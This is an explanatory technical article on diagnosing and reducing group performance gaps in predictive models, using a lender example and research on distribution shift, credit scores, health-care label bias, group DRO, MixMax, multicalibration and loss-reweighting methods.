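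A gap that features explain may still be fixable. The lender's model might be only 75% accurate on thin files because it trained on too few of them. Controlling for thin files would then "explain" much of D's gap, even though more data could close it. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the check cannot distinguish a poor fit from a difference that even the best model would have. It is therefore best to look at a learning curve first.

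The check also becomes uninformative if the other features nearly determine the group. A flexible model can then learn a separate rule for each group even without the group attribute, and controlling for those features will explain the gap whatever its cause. This can easily happen in a table with many columns, such as birthplace, language and neighborhood.

### Simulated groups and census groups

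Pfohl and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated data with two groups and one feature. For each structure, they drew 70,000 cases, trained gradient-boosted trees on 50,000 and tested them on the other 20,000. They compared a model that didn't use the attribute, one that did, and separate models for each group. In the simulation of outcome shift, a higher value of the feature made the outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other.

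The results largely matched the theory. Adding the group attribute as an input improved log loss in every structure except covariate shift, unless the feature already separated the groups. Recall and specificity didn't always improve, because one often rose while the other fell. For models without the attribute, controlling for the feature removed the difference in log loss between groups only under covariate shift or when the feature separated the groups.

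They then used census data from California, whose true causal graph is unknown. One task, with about 950,000 people, was to predict who earns more than $50,000. The other, with about 729,000 people on low incomes, was to predict who has public health insurance. The groups were six categories of race and ethnicity, whose base rates differed widely. In the income data, about 20% of Hispanic people earned more than $50,000, compared with 50% of White people.

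Knowing a person's race or ethnicity improved income predictions only slightly, but it improved health insurance predictions for nearly all groups. The features explained more of the differences between groups for income than for health insurance, where they generally did not explain the differences. One possible reason is that the data has too few features, since two people with the same recorded features might live in places where enrollment differs.

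The smallest group in the income data, with 8,910 people, combined Native Americans, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders. The shared model was miscalibrated for them. Adding race and ethnicity as a feature didn't correct this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group poorly because it was a small part of the data. This is a good reason to compare the shared model with both a model that includes group membership as a feature and a model trained only on the group.

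All of this assumes that the data represent the people the model will be used on. Lenders, for example, usually see repayment only for applicants they approved. If approval depended only on the group and the features in the table, the best model that uses the group attribute would still be right for everyone. If approval also depended on something related to repayment but missing from the table, such as a loan officer's impression, the model could be wrong for rejected applicants. The lender can't detect this error from the approved loans alone.

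### Demographic groups and US states

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures how often the relation between features and outcome differs in tabular data, and introduces a benchmark called WhyShift. Such benchmarks were scarce for tables, as *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) also notes.

They began with five datasets that researchers commonly use to compare demographic groups: Adult, COMPAS, a US health survey called BRFSS, and two census tasks. In each, they trained XGBoost on the largest group defined by sex and race and tested it on the smallest. In Adult, for example, they trained on white men and tested on non-white women. They then calculated

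relative regret = (error of the transferred model / error of the best model for the target group) − 1

If the transferred model is wrong 22% of the time and the best model for the target group is wrong 20%, the relative regret is 10%. Unlike disparity, relative regret excludes error that no model of the same type could avoid.

Relative regret was small in all five datasets, so a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained on the smallest group itself. Liu and colleagues conclude that these groups differ mainly in their features. But a model trained on a small group has few rows to learn from, and if it is weak, the model trained on the largest group will look better than it should.

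This study and the one by Pfohl and colleagues both include the public health insurance task, and their results can both be right even though they seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues counted mistakes, while Pfohl and colleagues also measured log loss and compared six categories of race and ethnicity. Knowing the group can improve the risk estimates for many people, which improves the log loss, without changing many decisions.

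Differences between places were much larger. A model trained on Californian data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 was wrong about 28% of the time in Puerto Rico. Predicting a low income for everyone would have been wrong only 10.6% of the time, because 89.4% of the people in the Puerto Rican data earned less than $50,000. The California model's relative regret was therefore at least 160%.

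To find out why accuracy fell, Liu and colleagues used a method that compares the two places on the kinds of people found in both. A classifier learns to tell residents of the two places apart, and the people it can't place with confidence get the most weight. If P is the place where the model was trained, Q is the new place, and S is this shared population, then

change in loss = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

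Here R_P and R_Q are the model's expected losses on people with given features in each place, and E is the average over the population in the subscript. The first and last terms reflect a change in features. The middle term holds the features fixed, so it reflects a change in how they relate to the outcome.

Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, matches each term to a remedy. If the first term is large, reweighting the training data may help. If the second is large, better features or newly collected data may help. If the third is large, the remedy is to get labeled examples of the kinds of people who were missing from the training data.

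The benchmark's seven main examples show how much the causes vary.

| Training data and new data | Prediction | Drop in accuracy | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 points | 100% |
| California to Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Same address a year ago | 8.3 points | 82% |
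| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 points | 62% |
| California to Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 points | 60% |
| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 points | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last example by sampling people of different ages. They examined 169 pairs of places or periods across the seven settings. In 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a changed relation between features and outcome accounted for over half of the drop, though the paper's introduction gives 80%. In the wider benchmark, however, changes in the features themselves dominated in comparisons over time and in most of the traffic-accident settings.

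These results imply limits to what reweighting rows alone can achieve. A flexible model already comes close to the best prediction for each group when the relation is the same across groups, and when it differs, no weighting of Californian records can reliably reproduce the relation in Puerto Rico. In tests of 22 algorithms with more than 86,000 configurations, methods that reweight or resample groups and outcomes did not clearly improve on ordinary XGBoost.

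Adding a new feature was more effective. Liu and colleagues trained one model on each place, then fitted a small decision tree to find the people for whom the models' predictions differed most. The largest differences were among college graduates in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Since these jobs depend heavily on communication, and Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico, the researchers added English proficiency to the features. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1.

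Even then, the model was 79.7% accurate in Puerto Rico, well below the 89.4% from predicting a low income for everyone, so English proficiency can't be the whole explanation. English proficiency also made no significant difference when the model was trained on data from California and used in South Dakota. Another experiment added 250 labeled Puerto Rican records to the training data. Records from the group where the two models disagreed helped more than records chosen at random.

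### Credit scores and thin files

In May 2021, Blattner and Nelson reported that credit scores were less predictive for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. They applied several of these checks to this gap, distinguishing modeling bias, which better training could fix, from data bias, which comes from the credit reports.

They first built their own models from 364,979 applicants, of whom 22.9% belonged to minorities and 28.3% had low incomes. The random forest and XGBoost used 219 features of each credit report, and a logistic regression used 35. These models performed about as well as the commercial score and had similar gaps between groups. Neither training a separate model for each group nor reweighting the data to represent the groups equally reduced the gaps much. The gaps were therefore not mainly due to features relating differently to the outcome in each group, or to some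 groups having too little weight in training.

The contents of the files mattered more. Minority and low-income applicants more often had few loans on record, short histories, past defaults or only one type of loan. These differences explained roughly half of the gap in predictive power. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson offer two explanations. Some lenders don't report missed payments to the credit bureaus, which makes the labels less reliable, and some groups' defaults may be inherently harder to predict because their finances are less stable.

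Blattner and Nelson inferred minority status from names and addresses. Proxies like this tend to understate differences between groups, so the true gap for minorities may be somewhat wider than the one they measured.

They also estimated how the gap affects loan approvals, using a model of how lenders combine a credit score with other information. In this model, random error in the score had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Making the score equally precise for everyone would cut disparities in approval rates by up to half. Much of the gain for minority applicants would come from approving people whom lenders had wrongly rejected.

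More complete records would address the cause directly, but people need credit to build a credit history. Applicants whom lenders reject because of a thin file therefore tend to keep a thin file, so the gap can persist even if every lender uses the best available model.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Learning curves, separate models and reweighted comparisons all rely on the recorded outcome. If that outcome is a poor measure of what the developer cares about, a model can pass all these checks and still do badly on a group.

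This happened with a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined the score's results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for a program with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

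The score was meant to identify patients with complex health needs, but the developer had trained it to predict the cost of their care. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. The model learned this pattern and gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted. An audit that compared predictions with actual costs could easily have missed the problem, because the costs really were lower.

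Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by checking the score against a second outcome. They linked the score to diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, and compared these measures for Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

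The developer then confirmed the bias on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new label, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The new version predicted a combination of cost and chronic conditions and reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives the reduction as 84%. The researchers also offered other organizations free help removing bias from health care algorithms.

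The new label may still make people with poor access to care look healthier than they are, because a chronic condition enters a patient's record only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Blood pressure and laboratory results depend less on diagnosis, but they are also missing for people who rarely see a doctor.

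## Raising worst-group performance when group labels are available

Once the lender has checked that its recorded outcomes are sound, it can try to make the model more accurate for group D. Most methods for this use group labels, which record the group each row belongs to. Some methods need these labels for every training row, and others only for the validation rows. A few also need the label of each new applicant.

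### Balancing the training data

Balancing makes every group count equally in training, whatever its size. The lender can do this by subsampling, which means randomly discarding rows from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. It can also keep all the rows and reweight them. With n rows in K groups, each row in group k gets the weight

n / (K · nₖ)

where nₖ is the number of rows in the group. Suppose the lender's training set has 13,333 rows, in the same proportions as its test set.

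| Group | Training rows | Rows after subsampling | Weight per row | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 400 | 0.42 | 3,333 |
| B | 3,333 | 400 | 1.00 | 3,333 |
| C | 1,600 | 400 | 2.08 | 3,333 |
| D | 400 | 400 | 8.33 | 3,333 |

After balancing, the training objective is the unweighted average of the group losses, so a small gain in A can no longer make up for a large loss in D. Balancing attribute-by-label groups also makes each outcome equally common for every value of the attribute, so the attribute alone no longer predicts the outcome and is less useful as a shortcut.

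Subsampling would discard 88% of the lender's rows. If the lender balanced eight attribute-by-label groups and only 80 applicants in D had defaulted, it would keep at most 640 rows. Reweighting keeps every row, but one wrongly recorded applicant in D then has as much influence as 20 in A. Both methods also rely heavily on correct group labels, as Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2025) note in *Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy*.

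In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these methods on two image datasets and two text datasets, using attribute-by-label groups. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The next table averages the results over the four datasets and includes group DRO, which adjusts the group weights during training. The last two columns show how many points each method lost when they chose its settings by average validation accuracy, and when they allowed only weak regularization. Regularization is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as penalizing large model weights or ending training early.

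| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Loss if chosen by average accuracy | Loss with weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5% | 15.6 | 9.4 |
| Subsampling by outcome | 69.6% | 24.4 | 8.5 |
| Reweighting by outcome | 76.2% | 13.1 | 6.5 |
| Subsampling by group | 78.8% | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Reweighting by group | 78.4% | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 14.9 | 10.3 |

Subsampling by group came within 2 points of group DRO and took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO. Most of group DRO's lead came from one text dataset, MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and the best balancing method scored 69.6%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading pattern in MultiNLI affects only a small part of the data, so the harm from balancing cancels out the benefit.

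Group labels mattered more in validation than in training. Reweighting by group instead of by outcome, which requires group labels for every training row, raised worst-group performance by about 2 points. Without group labels in validation, every method did at least 10 points worse. A developer who can label only a few thousand rows should therefore start with the validation set.

Reweighting needs regularization because a large network can fit every training row almost perfectly. All the losses are then close to zero, and multiplying them by 8.33 makes little difference. When a straight boundary can separate the data, unregularized logistic regression settles on the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the positions of the nearest rows and not on their weights. Subsampling can move the boundary by removing some of those rows. According to Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues,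 subsampling helps when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A larger group will then usually include more extreme rows, which push the boundary toward the smaller group, and discarding rows from the larger group reduces this imbalance.

None of these four datasets is a table, and Liu and colleagues' tests on tables showed no clear gain from reweighting or resampling.

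Balancing by outcome also changes the risk estimates. In group D, 20% of applicants default, so giving both outcomes equal weight makes each defaulter count four times as much as each repayer. In a flexible model, this multiplies the estimated odds of default by four, so an applicant whose real risk is 20% gets an estimate of 50%. The lender would have to divide the estimated odds by four before using them to set interest rates. If it only wants to identify more defaulters in D, it could get roughly the same result by training the model as usual and lowering D's threshold from 50% to 20%.

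### Changing the threshold after training

In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) propose training large neural networks in the standard way, then using validation data to choose a separate decision threshold for each value of the attribute. In the settings they studied, the networks' scores for rare groups had shifted in a consistent direction, and changing the threshold can compensate for such a shift.

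Menon and colleagues' other correction retrains only the network's last layer, using data with fewer rows from the dominant groups. They report that correcting a finished model was competitive with changing how the whole network trains. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, also retrain the final classifier, using a separate part of the data. Tree ensembles have no last layer to retrain, but adjusting thresholds works with any model that produces a score.

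To set the threshold for group D, the lender would try a range of values on its validation applicants and keep the one with the highest minimum of recall and specificity. This is enough if the model ranks D's applicants well but scores them all too low or too high. If it ranks them badly, no threshold will help much. When the scores are unrelated to default, recall and specificity add up to about 100%, so the lower of the two can't exceed 50%. The AUC within group D shows how much a new threshold could achieve. The lender should also measure the result on applicants not used to choose the threshold, because a threshold chosen on 60 defaulters will partly fit noise.

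*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) cites an earlier proof that setting a separate threshold for each group gives the most accurate classifier satisfying a fairness constraint, if the scores equal the true probabilities. Tests in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) are consistent with this result, since calibrating the scores first led to fairer classifiers. Those tests, which included census income data, measured parity between groups, not worst-group accuracy. Methods that change the training were sometimes more accurate but usually could not reach the same level of parity as corrections made after training.

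The main objection to group thresholds is that they openly treat people differently because of their group. If the threshold is 20% in D and 50% in A, the lender will flag an applicant from D with an estimated risk of 35% but pass an applicant from A with the same estimate. This objection is weaker if the model underestimates risk in D, because applicants with the same score then have different risks, and a separate threshold corrects for the error. If the scores are accurate in both groups, the lender is holding two people with the same risk to different standards and needs a better justification than a higher worst-group score. The setting also matters, because a lower threshold offers more people extra care in a screening program but refuses more people credit in lending.

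The law may determine whether a lender can use different thresholds for different groups. The US ban on protected attributes in credit risk models seems to largely rule out separate thresholds by race or sex. In the European Union, providers may sometimes process sensitive data to correct bias, but that doesn't establish whether a lender may apply different thresholds. Deng and Hsu (2024) note in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* that legal or privacy concerns can also make protected attributes unavailable during training or prediction.

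One way around this is to set thresholds by something the lender may use, such as whether an applicant has little credit history. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* also tests a version that uses estimates of the attribute when the attribute itself is unavailable. But inferring someone's race to apply a different rule is open to much the same objection as asking for it.

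### Group DRO

Balancing fixes the group weights before training, without knowing which groups will be hard to predict. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead minimizes the worst average loss over a set of possible reweightings of the data. In group DRO, these reweightings are all the mixtures of the named groups, and the objective is

min over models f of [ max over weights q of Σₖ qₖ · Lₖ(f) ]

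where the weights qₖ are at least zero and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the largest loss, so this is the same as minimizing the worst-group loss.

An algorithm that trained only on the worst group at each step would tend to jump back and forth between groups. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier method of this kind unstable. Their algorithm changes the weights gradually and alternates between two steps:

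1. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η · Lₖ), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the loss under the new weights.

Here are two rounds for the lender, with invented losses. To make the changes visible, η is 1, whereas Idrissi and colleagues used 0.1.

| Group | Starting weight | Loss in round 1 | New weight | Loss in round 2 | New weight |
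|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0.30 | 21.5% | 0.32 | 19.0% |
| B | 25% | 0.35 | 22.6% | 0.36 | 20.8% |
| C | 25% | 0.40 | 23.8% | 0.40 | 22.7% |
| D | 25% | 0.70 | 32.1% | 0.60 | 37.5% |

In round 1, D's weight becomes 0.25 × exp(0.70) = 0.503 before rescaling. The four groups' weights then add up to 1.569, so rescaling makes D's weight 32.1% of the total. After the model update, D's loss falls to 0.60 and A's rises slightly. D still has the largest loss, so its weight grows again in round 2. The weights stop changing only when all groups with nonzero weight have the same loss.

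In the table, all four groups are updated at once, but the published algorithm uses one row or a small batch at a time. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, where training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, the algorithm's error after T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Neural network losses aren't convex, but the algorithm behaved well on these networks in practice and took less than 5% longer than standard training.

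Group DRO needs regularization for the same reason as reweighting. If a network fits every training row, the loss is near zero for every group, leaving group DRO little to improve. A regularized network can't fit every row, so the choice of objective determines which groups it fits badly. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy with default settings was 41.1% for both group DRO and standard training. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, it was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for standard training. On the bird photographs, the same change gave 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for standard training.

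Even then, small groups overfit more. In the regularized group DRO model for birds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test rows in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an allowance to each group's loss during training:

Lₖ(f) + C / √nₖ

The constant C is chosen on validation data. If C is 2, the lender adds 0.10 to D's loss and 0.02 to A's, so training continues to favor D until D's training loss is clearly lower than A's. On the bird photographs, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and reduced average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. If C is too large, performance improves on small groups but worsens on large ones.

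Group DRO's advantage depends heavily on how well researchers tune the alternative. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% with group DRO and 47.8% with standard training, a difference of 41 points. Idrissi and colleagues found a difference of only 7 points on the same dataset, mainly because their standard training reached 79.7%. Their wider search over settings is probably part of the reason.

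Group DRO can also help when the groups are imperfect. In another test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, lower than with the right groups but more than twice that of standard training.

A more basic problem is that the group with the largest loss isn't always one that the model serves badly. In the earlier example, the applicants have identical records, 90% of them are in A, and 10% of those in A and 40% of those in D default. The table shows the average log loss in each group when the model must give everyone the same prediction and when it can use group membership.

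| Method | Predicted risk | Loss in A | Loss in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 13% | 0.329 | 0.900 |
| Balancing | 25% | 0.398 | 0.727 |
| Group DRO | 40% | 0.551 | 0.673 |
| Model that uses the group | 10% in A, 40% in D | 0.325 | 0.673 |

Group DRO predicts a 40% risk for everyone. D's loss can't go below 0.673, because its outcomes are hard to predict, and A's loss never gets that high. Group DRO therefore puts all the weight on D and overestimates the risk in A by a factor of four. At a threshold of 50%, it still predicts repayment for everyone, so worst-group accuracy stays at 60% in every row of the table. Group DRO works best when the model could fit the worst group better, and worst when that group's loss is high because its outcomes are noisy.

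### MixMax: group DRO for tree ensembles

Group DRO's gradual updates suit neural networks, which improve in many small steps. XGBoost adds whole trees that it doesn't later revise, so the lender can't easily alternate between changing the weights and changing the model. The lender can instead give every row a fixed weight before training, which raises the question of whether some fixed set of weights would lead to the same model as group DRO.

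Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist for convex losses, but show that they may not exist for neural networks. *MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) avoids this difficulty by considering all bounded prediction functions instead of the parameters of a particular network. Log loss is convex in a network's predictions even when it is far from convex in the network's parameters.

Their minimax theorem can be understood as a game between a developer, who chooses a model, and an opponent, who chooses the mixture of groups on which to test it. Choosing second is normally an advantage, but under the theorem that advantage disappears if the developer can choose any bounded function and the loss is bounded and convex in the predictions. The opponent can therefore go first and choose the hardest mixture, the one whose best possible model has the highest loss. For log loss and squared error,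 the best model for that mixture also solves group DRO.

For log loss, the best possible loss on a mixture is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the features are known. This uncertainty is concave in the mixture weights, so blending two mixtures leaves at least as much uncertainty as the average of the two. A search that keeps increasing this loss will therefore reach the hardest mixture instead of stopping at a lower local maximum. For squared error, the remaining variance is also concave.

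The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a separate model fₖ on each group, and estimate pₖ(x), how common each combination of features x is in the group.
2. Start with equal mixture weights λₖ.
3. Combine the separate models into the best prediction for the current mixture: f(x) = Σₖ λₖpₖ(x)fₖ(x) / Σₖ λₖpₖ(x).
4. Multiply each λₖ by exp(η · gₖ), where gₖ is the rate at which the mixture's loss rises with λₖ, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. Repeat steps 3 and 4, about 20 times for the tables in the paper.
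5. Train a final model on all the rows, giving each row in group k the weight λₖ/nₖ.

If the separate models were perfect, gₖ would be the combined model's loss on group k, so the weights would change as they do in group DRO. Unlike group DRO, MixMax recalculates the best model for the mixture every time the weights change, which takes little computation because the separate models already exist.

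Thudi and Maddison tested this with XGBoost on census income data from ten US states, with groups defined by race or sex. They also used the attribute labels that accompany the CelebA photographs to predict whether annotators had labeled a person attractive, with groups defined by youth or pale skin. They repeated each test with fewer features, making 12 settings in all. The table gives worst-group accuracy in seven of them.

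| Data and groups | Features | Separate model for each group | Balancing | MixMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by race | All | 79.1% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Income, by race | 1 | 60.0% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| Income, by sex | All | 81.2% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Income, by sex | 1 | 62.8% | 56.5% | 58.1% |
| CelebA, by youth | All | 77.0% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CelebA, by youth | 10 | 68.3% | 62.5% | 64.8% |
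| CelebA, by youth | 5 | 63.4% | 53.8% | 57.0% |

The paper's introduction reports relative gains over balancing of 2.3% to 5.9% when the relation between features and outcome differs moderately between groups. The detailed results table shows three clear improvements, with relative gains of 2.8%, 3.7% and 5.9% (1.6 to 3.2 percentage points). Most other settings were effectively ties, including all four that used every feature.

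The gains tended to be larger where there was more room for improvement. Thudi and Maddison measured this room as the accuracy of a separate model for each group minus the accuracy of balancing, and its correlation with the gain was 0.79. The gain is also measured relative to balancing, which may inflate the correlation a little. In one of the exceptions, with one feature and groups defined by race, the room was 6.3 points but the gain was zero.

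This pattern makes sense because, with only a few features, the model has to give the same prediction to people from groups that need different ones, and the weights determine which group the prediction suits. XGBoost can often fit every group at once when it has the full table. A lender with dozens of columns can therefore expect little from MixMax beyond what balancing already provides. Adding columns also makes it much harder to estimate how common each combination of features is, and the estimates can be poor in small groups.

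### Guarantees for many overlapping groups

Balancing, group DRO and MixMax protect only the groups on the lender's list. According to *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), researchers have mostly used simple, coarse groups, partly because only common attributes have labels. Two other approaches cover long lists of overlapping groups.

Multicalibration means good calibration in every group on the list. A developer sorts the predictions into bins, such as 30% to 40%, and compares predicted and actual rates for each group in each bin. If a difference exceeds a set limit, the developer shifts those predictions to remove it and checks again. Suppose the model predicts an average risk of 35% for 100 of 10,000 applicants, but only 25% of them default. Subtracting 10 points from their predictions reduces the average squared error by 0.10², or 0.01, on these 100 rows and by 0.0001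 over all 10,000.

Every correction reduces the squared error on the rows used for the check, so the process has to end. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the corrections make the model more complex. The developer also has to store the corrections and apply them to new cases in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

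A separate multicalibration step is not always worth the data it uses. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hansen and colleagues that compared multicalibration with ordinary calibration, such as isotonic regression, which replaces scores with observed default rates without reversing their order. On some benchmarks, training on more data and calibrating in the ordinary way gave better multicalibration than setting rows aside for the separate step. A developer should therefore calibrate the model in the ordinary way first and check each group. Multicalibration seems most useful when some groups are still miscalibrated and there are plenty of rows to spare.

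The other approach, multi-group learning, deals directly with accuracy instead of calibration. It requires a single model f to satisfy

Lₖ(f) ≤ (lowest loss on group k by any rule in a chosen class) + εₖ, for every group k

where εₖ is a small allowance. Each group thus has its own benchmark, which avoids group DRO's problem with noisy outcomes. If no rule in the class can predict D's outcomes well, the requirement for D is correspondingly modest.

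Deng and Hsu's MGL-Tree algorithm handles hierarchical groups, where any two groups either don't overlap or one contains the other. The lender could form a tree of such groups by dividing all applicants by race, then by sex, then by age. The algorithm starts with the best rule for everyone and works down the tree. At each group, it compares the rule inherited from the larger group above it with the best rule for that group alone, and switches only if the improvement is larger than chance could easily explain. A small group can therefore keep a rule learned from many more people. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) uses the same kind of tree to predict sets of possible outcomes instead of single ones.

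For a class of M rules and G groups, the allowance for a group with nₖ training rows is at most a constant times

√(log(M · G) / nₖ)

With 1,000 rules, going from 32 groups to 1,024 raises this by only about 15%, while quadrupling the rows in a group halves it. The number of rows in each group therefore matters far more than the number of groups.

Deng and Hsu tested MGL-Tree on 12 US census datasets, predicting income, health coverage and employment. It was consistently more accurate than one rule for everyone or a separate rule for each group, and in some cases it beat tree ensembles trained in the standard way. The order in which they divided the attributes made little difference. But predictions require each new person's group memberships, so using protected attributes raises the same legal questions as separate thresholds.

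### Collecting more rows from chosen groups

All these methods work with the rows the lender already has. If a learning curve shows that D's error is still falling, collecting more rows from D may help more than any reweighting. The curve fitted earlier predicts that 1,200 more applicants from D would reduce the group's error from 30% to 22.5%. A random sample would need about 40,000 new applicants to include that many from D, so it makes sense to look for people in D directly.

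Equal numbers from every group, the usual target, may be both unaffordable and unnecessary. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four attribute-by-label groups in a simplified model, where the features that carry the outcome and the attribute follow normal distributions. They calculated the mean group accuracy of the best linear classifier for 117,649 different mixes of the groups. Equal groups gave 92.1%. Every mix in the top tenth reached at least 91.8%, and many of these were far from equal.

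The developer can also use the same model to decide how to adjust an unequal mix of groups. The developer estimates how easily the features distinguish the two outcomes and the two values of the attribute. A formula then gives the change in group shares that raises mean group accuracy fastest, and the developer collects the next batch of rows accordingly. Where the estimates are unreliable, a simpler version uses only the direction of each change.

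Pan and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets and one text dataset, starting from three mixes where the theory predicted it would clearly beat equal groups. Mean group accuracy rose fastest when they followed the formula. In another test, they changed the mix by repeating existing bird photographs instead of collecting new ones. Worst-group accuracy went from 37.6% to 36.6% when they repeated photographs until the groups were equal, and to 54.1% when they used the mix the formula recommended. They also report results for discarding photographs, but one mean group accuracy is lower than the corresponding worst-group accuracy, which is impossible.

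Tabular data may behave differently, and the formula optimizes average performance rather than the performance of the worst group. For now, the lender could use a simpler rule: estimate a learning curve for each group, spend the next part of the budget on more data from the group with the worst performance, and measure again, stopping when that group's curve flattens.

New credit data is slow and costly to collect, because the lender finds out whether people repay only after approving their loans. It could approve a small random share of the applicants in D whom it would otherwise narrowly reject. Some would default, but the lender would learn how often its model is wrong about people it normally rejects.

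## Raising worst-group performance without group labels

If the lender never recorded who belongs to group D, it can't balance the groups or run group DRO. It can still reweight the training rows using the features, the outcomes and the model's errors. Each reweighting method assumes that members of a badly served group can be recognized, for example by their high losses or their similarity to one another. If that assumption is wrong, the method gives extra weight to the wrong rows.

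### Training on the highest losses

CVaR training minimizes the average loss over the fraction π of rows with the highest loss. At each step, the developer finds these rows under the current model and adjusts the model to reduce their loss. If the CVaR is low, every group that makes up at least a fraction π of the rows also has a low average loss.

Chi-squared DRO spreads the extra weight more gradually. Let wᵢ be the weight on row i, scaled so that the weights average 1. Standard training sets every weight to 1, while chi-squared DRO considers all weights that satisfy

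½ · average of (wᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ

and minimizes the largest weighted loss that any of them can produce. A larger ρ allows more uneven weights. Kim and colleagues give an equivalent formula for this largest loss:

min over η of [ η + √(1 + 2ρ) · √(average of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0)²) ]

A row's weight is proportional to the amount by which its loss exceeds the cutoff η, and rows with a loss below η get no weight.

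Both methods are sensitive to errors in the data. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 95% chance of repayment and the applicant does repay, but a clerk records a default. The log loss on that row is 3.0, and it grows as the model becomes more confident in the correct outcome. The next table shows the training weight on each of ten applicants, including this one. CVaR covers the two highest losses, and chi-squared DRO uses ρ = 1.87, which gives η = 0.1. The last column shows CVaR after discarding the row with the highest loss.

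| Loss | Standard training | CVaR | Chi-squared DRO | CVaR after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (wrong record) | 10% | 50% | 64% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 10% | 50% | 22% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.1 (six applicants) | 10% each | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training rows with wrong outcomes can easily outnumber the people the lender wants to help. If 2% of the lender's 13,333 training rows contain the wrong outcome, that is about 267 rows. Group D has 400 training rows, and at an error rate of 30% the model misclassifies only about 120 of them.

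Outcomes that are correct but unpredictable cause a similar distortion. In the earlier example, where every applicant has a 10% risk of default, the best model predicts 10% for everyone, but the model that minimizes CVaR at a 10% share predicts 50%. Raising the prediction reduces CVaR up to 50%, because the people who defaulted have the highest losses, and increases it after that, because the people who repaid do. Even at a 50% share, the model predicts 20%, double the true risk.

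DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization) handles wrong records by discarding the small fraction of rows with the highest losses at each step and applying CVaR or chi-squared DRO to the rest. The developer has to guess the fraction. If it is too small, bad records remain, and if it is too large, DORO discards correct records from the worst-served group, because wrong records and model errors both produce high losses. Trimming also does little about unpredictable outcomes. In the example where everyone has a 10% risk, discarding 2% of the rows would leave the prediction at 50%.

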